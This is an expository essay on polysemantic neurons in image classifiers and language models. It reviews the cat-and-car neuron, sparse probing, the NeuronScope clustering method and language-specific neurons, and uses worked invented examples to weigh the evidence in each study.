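*Zoom In* cites only images optimized to activate the cat-and-car neuron as evidence that it isn't responding to a property cats and cars share. Testing the neuron on drawings of simple shapes might have revealed such a property.

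The essay also distinguishes polysemantic neurons from multifaceted ones, which respond to different forms of the same thing. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right. Over three layers, the two pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron then responds to either orientation. Olah and colleagues do not count this later neuron as polysemantic because both inputs are dog heads, even though the network processes them separately.

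### A car detector spread over dog neurons

Olah and colleagues also had evidence that did not depend on what the optimized images looked like. In layer mixed4c, two layers before the cat-and-car neuron, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. Its weights make it respond to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The car neuron's output goes to a number of neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than to another car neuron.

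The network had a neuron specifically for cars before it combined that neuron's output with dog features, which suggests that the mixture isn't simply a failure to tell cars and dogs apart. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

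In an invented example, three neurons, A, B and C, each detect one breed of dog, and a car activates all three moderately. One neuron in the next layer detects cars by computing A + B + C − 7, and another detects terriers by computing A − B/2 − C/2. Both output zero if the result is negative.

| Picture | A | B | C | Car neuron | Terrier neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
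| Spaniel | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hound | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Terrier and spaniel | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Three neurons can represent four features as long as each picture contains only one of the features. When a terrier and a spaniel appear together, the car neuron responds even though there is no car, and the terrier neuron responds only half as strongly as it does to a terrier alone.

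The weights are good evidence that information about cars reaches neurons that respond to dogs, but the reason is less certain. Calling the result arbitrary packing assumes that the cars and dogs that excite a given neuron have nothing useful in common, and *Zoom In* does not test that assumption.

### The V-shape reading

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew his interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron in October 2026. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he recalls opening a grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times and, for once, asking what single thing they might all show. He decided almost immediately that the neuron detects V-shapes. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point.

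HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose. IBTimes UK adds V-shaped flames and fox faces. The neuron does not respond to the dobermann's face, the snail's shell or rounded shapes in general.

These cases differ in how much they support the new reading. Fox faces add little, since *Feature Visualization* had already found foxes in 2017 and still called the neuron a mixture. A bullet train has a shiny front with a windshield, so a neuron that detected the fronts of cars might well respond to it by mistake. Flames and pool tables are more informative because they resemble cats and cars only in outline. But their value as evidence depends on how strongly the neuron responds to them. If the corner of a pool table produced only a tenth of the activation of a cat's face,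 the response could be one of the weak, unsystematic ones that many neurons have.

Cat legs, the third trigger in *Zoom In*, are harder to explain as a V shape, though a pair of them might form a V from some angles.

Cammarata has since qualified the claim. According to HeadTopics, a revision of the essay on October 30 clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V-shape as their shared feature. This is easier to reconcile with the whiskers in the optimized images, but it makes the claim less distinctive. A pure V-shape detector should respond strongly to a black V drawn on white paper. A neuron that detects cats and cars with a V-shape in common might respond only weakly to the drawing, and someone who believed it had two separate meanings could then argue that it still responds mainly to cats and cars.

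Drawn shapes would therefore be a good test, as they were for the curve detectors. Researchers could vary the angle of the V, turn it upside down, and round its point. They could also compare cats with narrow and wide faces, or cars with pointed and flat fronts, to see whether the activation changes with shape when the object stays the same. If the V-shape reading is right, the incoming weights should also show that parts of cats and cars excite the neuron from positions along the same V.

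Other researchers have not yet confirmed the interpretation. HeadTopics quotes academics in South Africa who caution that the findings are unverified and have not been peer reviewed, and IBTimes UK reports that a technical companion paper is still to come.

An older result makes it more plausible that shape could connect images of different objects. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and continued its training on places. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept the same best-matching concept and 117 changed, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. Among the units that changed, the old and new concepts had similar shapes in 47 cases, similar textures in 31 and similar colors in 18. In another 13 cases the two concepts were similar types of object, and only 8 had no clear similarity.

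This suggests that a unit with an object label can be responding to a simpler visual property, which stays much the same when the label changes. But the comparison is of one unit at two stages of training, whereas the cat-and-car neuron responds to both kinds of image at the same stage. The judgments of similarity were also made after the fact, and two randomly chosen concepts might often share a color or texture.

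Cammarata extends his reading to the rest of the network, which affects how to interpret the car detector in *Zoom In*. He says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If so, the car detector may feed into a "dog" neuron in the next layer because that neuron responds to, say, any object that faces left, not because the network has packed two unrelated things together. Each such neuron should then respond to cars and dogs in the same pose, whereas superposition would give no particular reason for the poses to match. This is a clearer test than the V-shape offers because it covers many neurons at once.

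Even if Cammarata is right about these neurons, other cases would need their own explanation. For example, Dreyer and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars, which have no obvious feature in common.

### Logical formulas for neurons

Arguments about single neurons don't establish how typical those neurons are. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied this question by extending *Network Dissection*, which gives each unit one label and so cannot describe a unit that responds to two things. They instead searched for logical combinations of concepts, using operators such as AND, OR and NOT, that best matched each unit's behavior.

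Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels in a dataset, of which 40 fall on cats, 40 on cars and 20 on other things. Cats and cars each cover 100 pixels in the dataset, and the unit never marks the 50 car pixels that show cars from the side.

| Description | Pixels it covers | Overlap with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 100 | 40 | 0.25 |
| car | 100 | 40 | 0.25 |
| cat OR car | 200 | 80 | 0.36 |
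| cat OR (car AND NOT side view) | 150 | 80 | 0.47 |

*Network Dissection* would label a neuron that responds to both cats and cars as either a cat detector or a car detector, with equal justification. Longer formulas that combine concepts match the neuron better and show that it responds to both.

Mu and Andreas found that many units in an image classifier correspond to abstract but coherent visual concepts, while others detect several unrelated ones. They classed 31% of the units as polysemantic, which suggests that the cat-and-car neuron was not an isolated case, but also that most units in the same layer had formulas that made sense as a whole.

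The formulas cannot show whether the parts of a mixture are really unrelated, because they can only use concepts in their vocabulary. A list such as Broden's has categories for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colors, but none for shapes. If a neuron detected V-shapes, the best available formula might well be "cat OR car", and a reader would count the neuron as polysemantic. Some of the 31% could therefore be neurons with a single meaning that the vocabulary lacks. A polysemantic neuron could also be counted as having a single meaning, because a formula of limited length leaves out further triggers that would improve the match only slightly.

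Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to change what the classifier does. If a unit's formula contains an unexpected concept, a user can cut an object of that kind out of one picture and paste it into another. If the unit in the invented example helps the classifier recognize cats, pasting the front of a car into a picture should push the classifier towards "cat". Mu and Andreas report that such "copy-paste" images alter the model's behavior in predictable ways.

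This is stronger evidence than a good match between a formula and a unit because it shows that an apparently irrelevant object can affect the classifier's answer. But it does not settle whether the unit is responding to a property the objects share. A V-shape detector would also respond to a pointed car front, so pasting one in would still push the classifier towards "cat". To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to paste in a car with a round front and see whether the effect disappears.

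## Language-model neurons that fire on unrelated text

Researchers can study neurons in a language model's MLP layers much as they study those in an image classifier, except that the top-activating examples are passages of text. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had people describe the patterns in such passages for 160 neurons. They picked ten neurons at random from the 4,096 in each layer of a 16-layer transformer. The model has 247 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia.

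### Patterns in the top 25 inputs

Geva and colleagues computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. A prefix is the start of a sentence up to some word, so "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". A graduate student in language processing then read the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most and described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. The researchers called repeated words or phrases shallow patterns and shared topics semantic patterns.

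The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fit at least one pattern. One neuron responded to prefixes that end with the word "substitutes", another to prefixes about military bases, and another to text about television shows.

The patterns listed for a neuron can overlap, so an average of 3.6 patterns does not mean that a typical neuron has 3.6 unrelated meanings. The student listed two patterns for one neuron in layer 5. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 ended in "press" and four concerned the news. Three of those four also ended in "press", as in "Groening told the press". Most people would probably conclude that this neuron detects the word "press", whether it refers to journalists, to pushing a button or to a wrestling move.

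The labels are also somewhat inconsistent. The student marked the Groening prefix as related to the news, but not one in which staff members "told gaming press" something. Only one student examined each neuron. Geva and colleagues assumed that three of 25 prefixes would rarely share a pattern by chance, but they did not check this against random prefixes. Bolukbasi and colleagues later found with BERT that people sometimes see patterns in randomly drawn text.

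However, the top 25 prefixes leave out nearly all the prefixes a neuron responds to. On 4,000 prefixes from outside the training data, Geva and colleagues found that a typical prefix activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so the average neuron must be active on the same share of prefixes. Many of these activations are probably weak, but some could reflect further meanings that don't appear in the top 25.

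Geva and colleagues also examined which words each neuron promotes. They multiplied the neuron's output vector by the matrix the model uses to score possible next words, and took the word with the highest score. For a neuron in layer 15, this word was "part", and 92% of its top 50 prefixes continued with "part". For a neuron in layer 12, the word was "jail", but only 4% of its top 50 prefixes continued with "jail".

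A neuron has only one output vector, so the second neuron pushes the model towards "jail" whatever made it fire. A low rate of exact matches is weak evidence of unrelated meanings, because the other 48 prefixes may have nothing to do with jail, or they may also concern crime but continue with a different word.

### A neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean

*Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues, describes a much-cited example of a more clearly mixed neuron, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. Anything these have in common is probably also shared by a great deal of other text.

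The neuron belongs to a very small model with one transformer block and 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public dataset that includes web pages, scientific papers and computer code. They chose a small model to test whether a sparse autoencoder could find directions with clearer meanings than the neurons. Because its 512 neurons have to process everything from Korean to computer code, the example is weak evidence of how common such mixtures are in models with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

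Bricken and colleagues found other mixed neurons while checking whether the autoencoder's directions merely duplicated single neurons. For several directions, they looked for the neuron with the most similar activations over about 40 million tokens. The closest match for a direction that responds to Arabic script was neuron 489, which responds to various languages other than English, with only a small share of Arabic. The closest match for a Base64 direction was neuron 470, which also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. These two mixtures are less puzzling than the first, since "not English" describes what neuron 489 responds to fairly well, and "text for computers" does the same for neuron 470.

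The Arabic case also shows that a property can be present in a layer but nearly impossible to find by looking at single neurons. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons and found Arabic script for only one neuron, which had one example in Arabic, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The autoencoder's Arabic direction combined many neurons, 27 of them with weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value.

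Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages can easily share a neuron because they rarely occur together. The same could be true of citations and Korean text. But Bricken and colleagues also give a reason to expect polysemantic neurons even in a network without superposition.

Suppose four kinds of text, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each has its own correct next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The model's loss on each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token.

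| The neuron fires on | Loss when it fires | Loss when it does not | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0, a quarter of the time | ln 3 ≈ 1.10, three quarters of the time | 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69, half the time | ln 2 ≈ 0.69, half the time | 0.69 |

If a neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's next token with certainty but must choose among three tokens the rest of the time. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always chooses between two tokens. This mixed neuron gives a lower average loss, so training should favor it even if A and B have nothing in common.

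Bricken and colleagues arrived at this example after training models in which usually only one neuron fired at a time. This should have prevented superposition, which requires several neurons to fire together, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

### Blinded ratings of neurons and autoencoder features

To compare the small model's neurons with the autoencoder's directions, or features, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers on the project, rated both without knowing which was which. Bricken and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on top-activating examples, so they divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn formed an interpretation of the unit as a whole and then scored individual intervals against it. The score is a sum of these ratings:

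| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the tokens that the unit promotes fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, are their effects clearly separate in size from those that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14 because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens cannot also get the extra point for separation. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues regarded anything scoring above 8 as quite interpretable.

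A score of 0 means that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. A neuron with many unrelated triggers would likely score 0, but a neuron with one obscure meaning could too. Because the rubric is based on a single interpretation, it cannot separate a neuron with two clear meanings from one with twenty. Blinding reduces the risk of bias, but a rater who expects neurons to look muddled might often guess correctly which units are neurons.

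An automated comparison gave a similar result. The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature and neuron from examples, then used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were considerably better for features than for neurons. When Claude used the explanations to judge whether a feature or neuron promotes a given token, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

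The ratings are therefore good evidence that most neurons in this one small layer lack a clear single meaning that a person or Claude could find, but much weaker evidence about why they lack one.

### How a sparse probe finds neurons

The studies above start with a neuron and look for what activates it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with a property of text and looks for the neurons that predict it. It covers over 100 properties in seven Pythia language models, which were trained on the Pile and range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

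Their tool, a k-sparse probe, is a simple classifier that may use at most k neurons. To build one, they collect tokens with and without the property, and record the activations of all neurons in a layer on each token. They then choose k neurons and fit the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ))

Here p is the estimated probability that the token has the property, a₁ to aₖ are the activations of the chosen neurons, and fitting sets the weights w and the constant c. Finally, the researchers test the probe on tokens left out of the fitting.

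Choosing the neurons is the difficult step, because a layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons and so about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first discard neurons whose average activation hardly differs between tokens with the property and tokens without it. For small k, they can then use an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the remaining neurons. For larger k, they fit a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, and repeat with fewer neurons each time. At k = 1, the result is the single neuron that best predicts the property.

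Precision and recall measure how well a probe detects a property. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that have the property, and recall is the share of tokens with the property that the probe flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A single neuron with high recall but low precision fires when the property is present, but also at other times. It may be polysemantic or respond to something broader than the property. For example, a neuron in the largest model fired on every passive verb, but also on neighboring prepositions and some participles, which suggests that it responds to a grammatical category that does not quite match the label.

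### Neurons that respond to many phrases

Gurnee and colleagues used these probes to look for neurons that detect compound words. They chose 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with its second word preceded by a different word. The probes used only the activations on the final token.

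For each phrase, Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that separated these passages almost perfectly. But when they ran the models on much broader text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. With only the first test, a researcher could easily have mistaken one of them for a neuron specific to "prime factors".

One of them is neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model, counting layers from 0. It fires on "factors" in "prime factors", but also on "Coven" in "International Coven", presumably the beginning of "International Covenant". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on parts of German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as *Schönheit* ("beauty"). Someone could therefore mistake it for a neuron about German words from the top 20 examples alone, or for one about arithmetic from the probe alone.

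These triggers may share something that Gurnee and colleagues did not recognize. Helping to complete words, which would be useful to a language model, could explain the two triggers that are unfinished words, but not "prime factors", which is already complete. Any explanation would also have to cover the neuron's many other triggers.

A simplified example shows how one neuron can respond to several phrases. Let x be 1 if the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the current token is "security" and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 1 for "social security" and 0 for either word alone. Without the constant −1, each word would activate the neuron by itself. Gurnee and colleagues found that strongly negative constants together with large input weights were most common in early layers, where most of these phrase neurons seem to be.

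The same neuron can detect a second phrase if it also receives inputs for "prime" and "factors". It then outputs 1 for both phrases, and also for "social factors" and "prime security", since any two of the four inputs are enough. Some of the odd phrases on which a real neuron fires could be accidents of this kind that serve no purpose in the network.

### Three neurons and one compound word

If a neuron fires on dozens of phrases, its activation alone does not identify the phrase for the rest of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that a few such neurons together can identify it. Their main example is three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" and mostly do not respond to phrases with only one of the two words. Each also responds to other text, some of which activates it more strongly than "social security" does.

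The following activations are invented, but they have the same structure:

| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| social media | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| national security | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| prime factors | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| credit card | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| magnetic field | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The passages for the "social security" probe resemble the first three rows. A threshold of 3 on neuron 1 classifies those rows correctly, but across all six rows it also accepts "prime factors". If the phrases were equally common, recall would stay at 100%, but precision would fall to 50% and the F1 score to 0.67. A higher threshold does not help, because the neuron responds more strongly to "prime factors" than to "social security".

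A later neuron could detect "social security" by adding up the activations of the three neurons. If it computed ReLU(sum − 10), it would output 3 for "social security" and 0 for everything else in the table, because "social security" excites all three neurons moderately while the other phrases each excite one strongly. In the real model, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other token combinations that Gurnee and colleagues observed.

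This works because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two phrases never cause a false detection by occurring together. Gurnee and colleagues argue that phrases are especially well suited to superposition for this reason and because there are far too many for each to have its own neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues present the three neurons as the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. The evidence is strong that single neurons are ambiguous and that a small group of them is much less so. The evidence that the layer represents more features than it has neurons is less direct, because nobody has counted the features. Gurnee and colleagues argue from plausibility, noting for example that GPT-3 has probably learned about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million).

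They also tested whether the phrases lie along directions unrelated to the neurons, which would make polysemantic neurons unsurprising. They compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best random mixtures of that layer's neurons. Single neurons predicted the phrases better, much as single units in image classifiers matched labeled concepts better than random mixtures did. The neurons therefore matter individually, even though none is dedicated to a phrase. But this does not establish that later layers add up the same three neurons to detect "social security".

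Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that seem to respond to a single context, such as French text, although they stress that they cannot rule out rare additional triggers. Another neuron's activation predicted whether text was the title of a scientific paper with an F1 score above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the other activations were on section titles, which are closely related to paper titles.

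### NeuronScope and clusters of explanations

The distinction between multifaceted and polysemantic neurons matters for *NeuronScope* (January 2026), a method that automatically groups a neuron's triggers. Liu and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, all much newer than the models above.

The method begins by collecting the excerpts of web text and chatbot conversations that most activate a neuron. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads these excerpts with the activating tokens marked and writes several broad explanations. It then splits each explanation into sentences of the form "This neuron activates when …", each with one condition.

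A second model turns every sentence into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering program groups sentences with similar vectors. Two similar sentences are enough to form a group. Liu and colleagues use the sentence nearest the center of each group as its initial description and ask GPT-4o to improve it over up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o writes eight new versions, and another model predicts the neuron's activations from each. The researchers keep the version whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

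Neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B is their main example. Its descriptions form three well-separated groups, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the neuron is polysemantic. This table lists it with three other layer-5 neurons they describe, along with a broader description that might cover each neuron's triggers:

| Neuron | Triggers that NeuronScope separates | Possible broader description |
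|---|---|---|
| 2941 | Familiar words with altered spelling; irregular strings with no recognizable base word; unusual runs of vowels or consonants | Unusual spelling |
| 6025 | Fields or attributes in code; keywords such as "Select" and "fields"; function names and their parameters | Code that specifies data |
| 10873 | Distinctive parts of compound brand or domain names; brand names formed from several words; words joined with internal capitals | Words run together |
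| 12085 | The token "Rolla"; towns known for an institution or event; towns anywhere in the world | Names of towns |

None of these neurons seems to fire on text as unrelated as citations and Korean. Neurons 2941 and 6025 seem multifaceted rather than polysemantic, and the three triggers of neuron 12085 are barely separate, since Rolla is a town in Missouri. For neuron 12085, an older method that produces a single description had listed cities such as Corvallis, Auburn, Pullman and Stillwater, often mentioned together with a university. All four are university towns, which is probably a better description than any of the three that NeuronScope produced.

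NeuronScope's main problem is that it clusters GPT-4o's descriptions of the excerpts, not the excerpts themselves. Separate clusters therefore show that GPT-4o described the triggers differently, but not that the neuron treats them differently or that they are unrelated. If GPT-4o describes the same excerpts once as "misspelled words" and once as "odd runs of consonants", one trigger can produce two clusters.

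The procedure can also lose a meaning. For neuron 8893, GPT-4o's first explanation was about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", while its other two were about comments, symbols and faulty fragments of code. Both kinds of explanation appear in the list of split sentences, but all six final descriptions are about code. Clustering programs of this type discard points that do not fit into any group, which may be why the trigger least like the others disappeared.

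Liu and colleagues report an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron for Llama, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 for the other two models. For the reasons above, these figures are not counts of unrelated meanings. They also come from the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, which may well respond to more things than typical neurons. The Llama figures may also miss some meanings, because the procedure selects the highest activations and so ignores a gated neuron's negative activations.

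The final descriptions predict activations to some extent. Their average correlation with the real activations ranges from 0.39 to 0.66. A correlation of 0.5 would account for about a quarter of the variance. Refinement over several rounds raised the correlation by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. Liu and colleagues compared refined and unrefined descriptions from the same clusters, so this improvement is evidence for the refinement but not for the clusters.

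New text would better test whether neuron 2941 has several meanings. A researcher could change one letter in familiar words, then two or three, until only an irregular string remains, and measure the activation at each step. If the neuron fires throughout, "unusual spelling" is probably an adequate description. If it fires at both ends of the series but not in the middle, the clusters correspond to separate triggers.

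## Neurons that respond across languages and scripts

Language models trained on text in many languages have some neurons that are active mainly in one language. According to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), altering a few hundred of these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B usually makes the model much worse at one language and barely affects six others. Because this result is about groups of neurons, a single neuron in the group could still respond to other things. Many other neurons are active in several languages, and their top examples can look as mixed as those of the one-layer model's neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests.

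### Telling a translation from a mixture

A neuron that fires on sentences about floods in both English and French has one meaning. A neuron that fires on floods in English and on taxes in French is polysemantic. The top examples of either neuron would include text in both languages, but translated sentences tell them apart, as these invented activations show:

| Sentence | Neuron for floods | Neuron for English floods and French taxes | Neuron for French |
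|---|---|---|---|
| "The river flooded the town" | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The same sentence in French | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| "The city raised taxes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same sentence in French | 0 | 8 | 6 |

A researcher can test whether a neuron has a single meaning across languages by translating its top English examples into French. If it does, the neuron should fire on the translations but not on other French sentences, and its activations in the two languages should be highly correlated over many sentence pairs. She can test for a mixture of meanings by translating the top examples from each language into the other. If the neuron has a mixture, it should not fire on the translations, and the correlation should be close to zero. Because translation changes the order and number of tokens, she should compare the highest activation in each sentence.

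A neuron can fail to respond to translations without being polysemantic. The letters "pain" mean "bread" in French, so a neuron that detects this string would respond to English text about injuries and French text about bakeries. Replacing the word with a synonym in each language would show that the neuron depends on the string.

In the table, the flood neuron and the mixed neuron both have an average activation of 4 in English and 4 in French. The usual method for finding language-specific neurons only compares how active a neuron is in each language, so it cannot distinguish the two.

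### Activation probability and entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through several models. For each neuron, they computed the activation probability pₖ, which is the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They then divided each probability by the sum over all languages and calculated the entropy of the result:

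H = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ, where qₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

Tang and colleagues' measure, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), is 0 if a neuron is active in only one language and highest if it is equally active in all of them. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, but also required an activation probability above a threshold in at least one language. The threshold was the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 for the largest Llama-2 model.

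Four invented neurons show how the selection works. Suppose that the entropy must be below 0.9 and the activation probability above 0.5:

| Neuron | p (English) | p (Chinese) | p (Japanese) | Entropy | Classified as specific to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51 | Chinese |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.84 | Chinese and Japanese |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 | None |
| D | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.37 | None |

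Neuron A's probabilities add up to 0.70, so its three shares are 0.07, 0.86 and 0.07, which gives an entropy of 0.51. Neuron D has the lowest entropy, but the threshold excludes it because it is almost never active. Neuron B counts as specific to two languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method labels a shared neuron as specific to each of its languages if its entropy is low enough. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the method to programming languages and reports that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

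A low entropy does not mean that the neuron has only one meaning. Neuron A is active on 5% of English tokens, which would be 5 million tokens in a sample of this size. The entropy would be the same whether those tokens were Chinese names or something unrelated to Chinese. Entropy also counts a barely positive activation the same as a very strong one.

In gated models such as Llama, the method uses only the gate value, so it does not record whether the neuron's full activation is positive or negative. A neuron with an English meaning when its activation is positive and a French one when it is negative would count as equally active in both languages.

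### What happens when researchers switch the neurons off

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the full distribution of a neuron's gate values, including negative ones, across languages. If the distributions for two languages barely overlap, the neuron separates those languages. The researchers studied seven languages and selected neurons for which one language, or a small group, stood apart from the rest. They then replaced each selected neuron's gate value with its average over the other languages.

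In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised average loss by about 1.2 in the target language, making the correct token about 3.3 times less likely. In the other languages, the loss rose by only 0.006. Shifting randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations raised the loss by only 0.013 in all the languages, so the size of the shift does not explain the large increase in the target language.

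Neurons selected by entropy alone were much less specific. Of the 4,587 that this method found in the same model, 989 also passed the stricter test, and altering those did almost no harm to other languages. Altering the remaining 3,598 harmed the target language only about five times as much as other languages.

Chinese was an exception even under the stricter method. Neurons specific to Chinese had almost no effect, whereas 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Tang and colleagues had already found that about 25% of the neurons for these two languages overlapped, and suggested that shared characters were the reason. A neuron that responds to shared characters need not be polysemantic.

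Some of the "English" neurons may be better described as neurons for non-English text. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons had a negative average gate value on English text, so the gate was mostly closed. Setting these neurons to their average for other languages, and the target language's own neurons to their usual level, made the model write in the target language 75% of the time. Doing the same with the English neurons that had positive averages worked only 15% of the time.

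Results on exam questions are less clear-cut. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, traced the output of Llama-2-7B back through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it. They selected neurons whose contributions were occasionally extreme in one language but not in others, and set them to zero. They also zeroed neurons selected by entropy and neurons selected at random.

| Neurons set to zero | English score | Chinese score | Vietnamese score |
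|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, selected by entropy | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, selected by contribution | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Chinese, selected by contribution | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, same number as for Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

The Vietnamese neurons selected by entropy had almost no effect. Those selected by contribution reduced the Vietnamese score to chance, but the English score also fell by over 10 percentage points. Le and Li describe such neurons as language-selective but non-exclusive. Even "selective" seems too strong for the Chinese neurons, which lowered the English and Vietnamese scores more than the Chinese score, although the Chinese score started low and had little room to fall.

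The choice to set neurons to zero may explain part of the difference between the studies. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) likewise found that zeroing language neurons did little harm, and suggests that zero may not switch a neuron off. However, Tang and colleagues also used zeros and found clear damage. In Llama-2-70B, zeroing the French neurons reduced GPT-4's rating of the model's French answers from 4.19 to 2.50 out of 10. The damage extended to Spanish answers, whose rating fell from 3.51 to 2.29.

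If altering a neuron associated with French also harms a model's Spanish, that is weak evidence that the neuron is polysemantic, because the two languages share many words and much of their grammar. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* reports that altering language neurons often disrupted information needed for a task, and attributes this to the neurons being polysemantic. But altering a neuron that only helps the model process French could also make the model worse at answering questions in French.

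A neuron may still have more than one meaning even if switching it off does no measurable damage outside one language. If switching off a French neuron also increased the loss by 1 on one English token in 10,000, the average English loss would rise by only 0.0001. An evaluation on Wikipedia text would also be unlikely to reveal a second response to something such as HTTP requests.

### Scripts and cultures

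A neuron labeled "Hindi" may respond to the script Hindi is written in. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this by converting sentences from their usual script into Latin letters. They used entropy to select language neurons for each version, then measured the overlap by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either.

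For most languages with a non-Latin script, this overlap was below 0.3. Verma and colleagues call the sets nearly disjoint, which seems slightly too strong for overlaps near 0.3, where two sets of 100 neurons would have 46 in common. But the two sets should have been nearly identical if the neurons responded to the language regardless of script. The romanized versions also shared almost no language neurons with English, so the neurons are not simply detecting the Latin alphabet.

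Randomly reordering the words in each sentence had much less effect. The overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. Low overlap between scripts also persisted in larger models that could translate romanized text fairly well, so a failure to understand that text is unlikely to explain the low overlap.

A neuron that responds to Devanagari, the script used for both Hindi and Marathi, should fire on text in either language. It has one meaning, but "Hindi" is the wrong label for it. Tang and colleagues may have seen a similar effect when they switched off neurons for Simplified Chinese and the model answered in a mixture of traditional characters and English.

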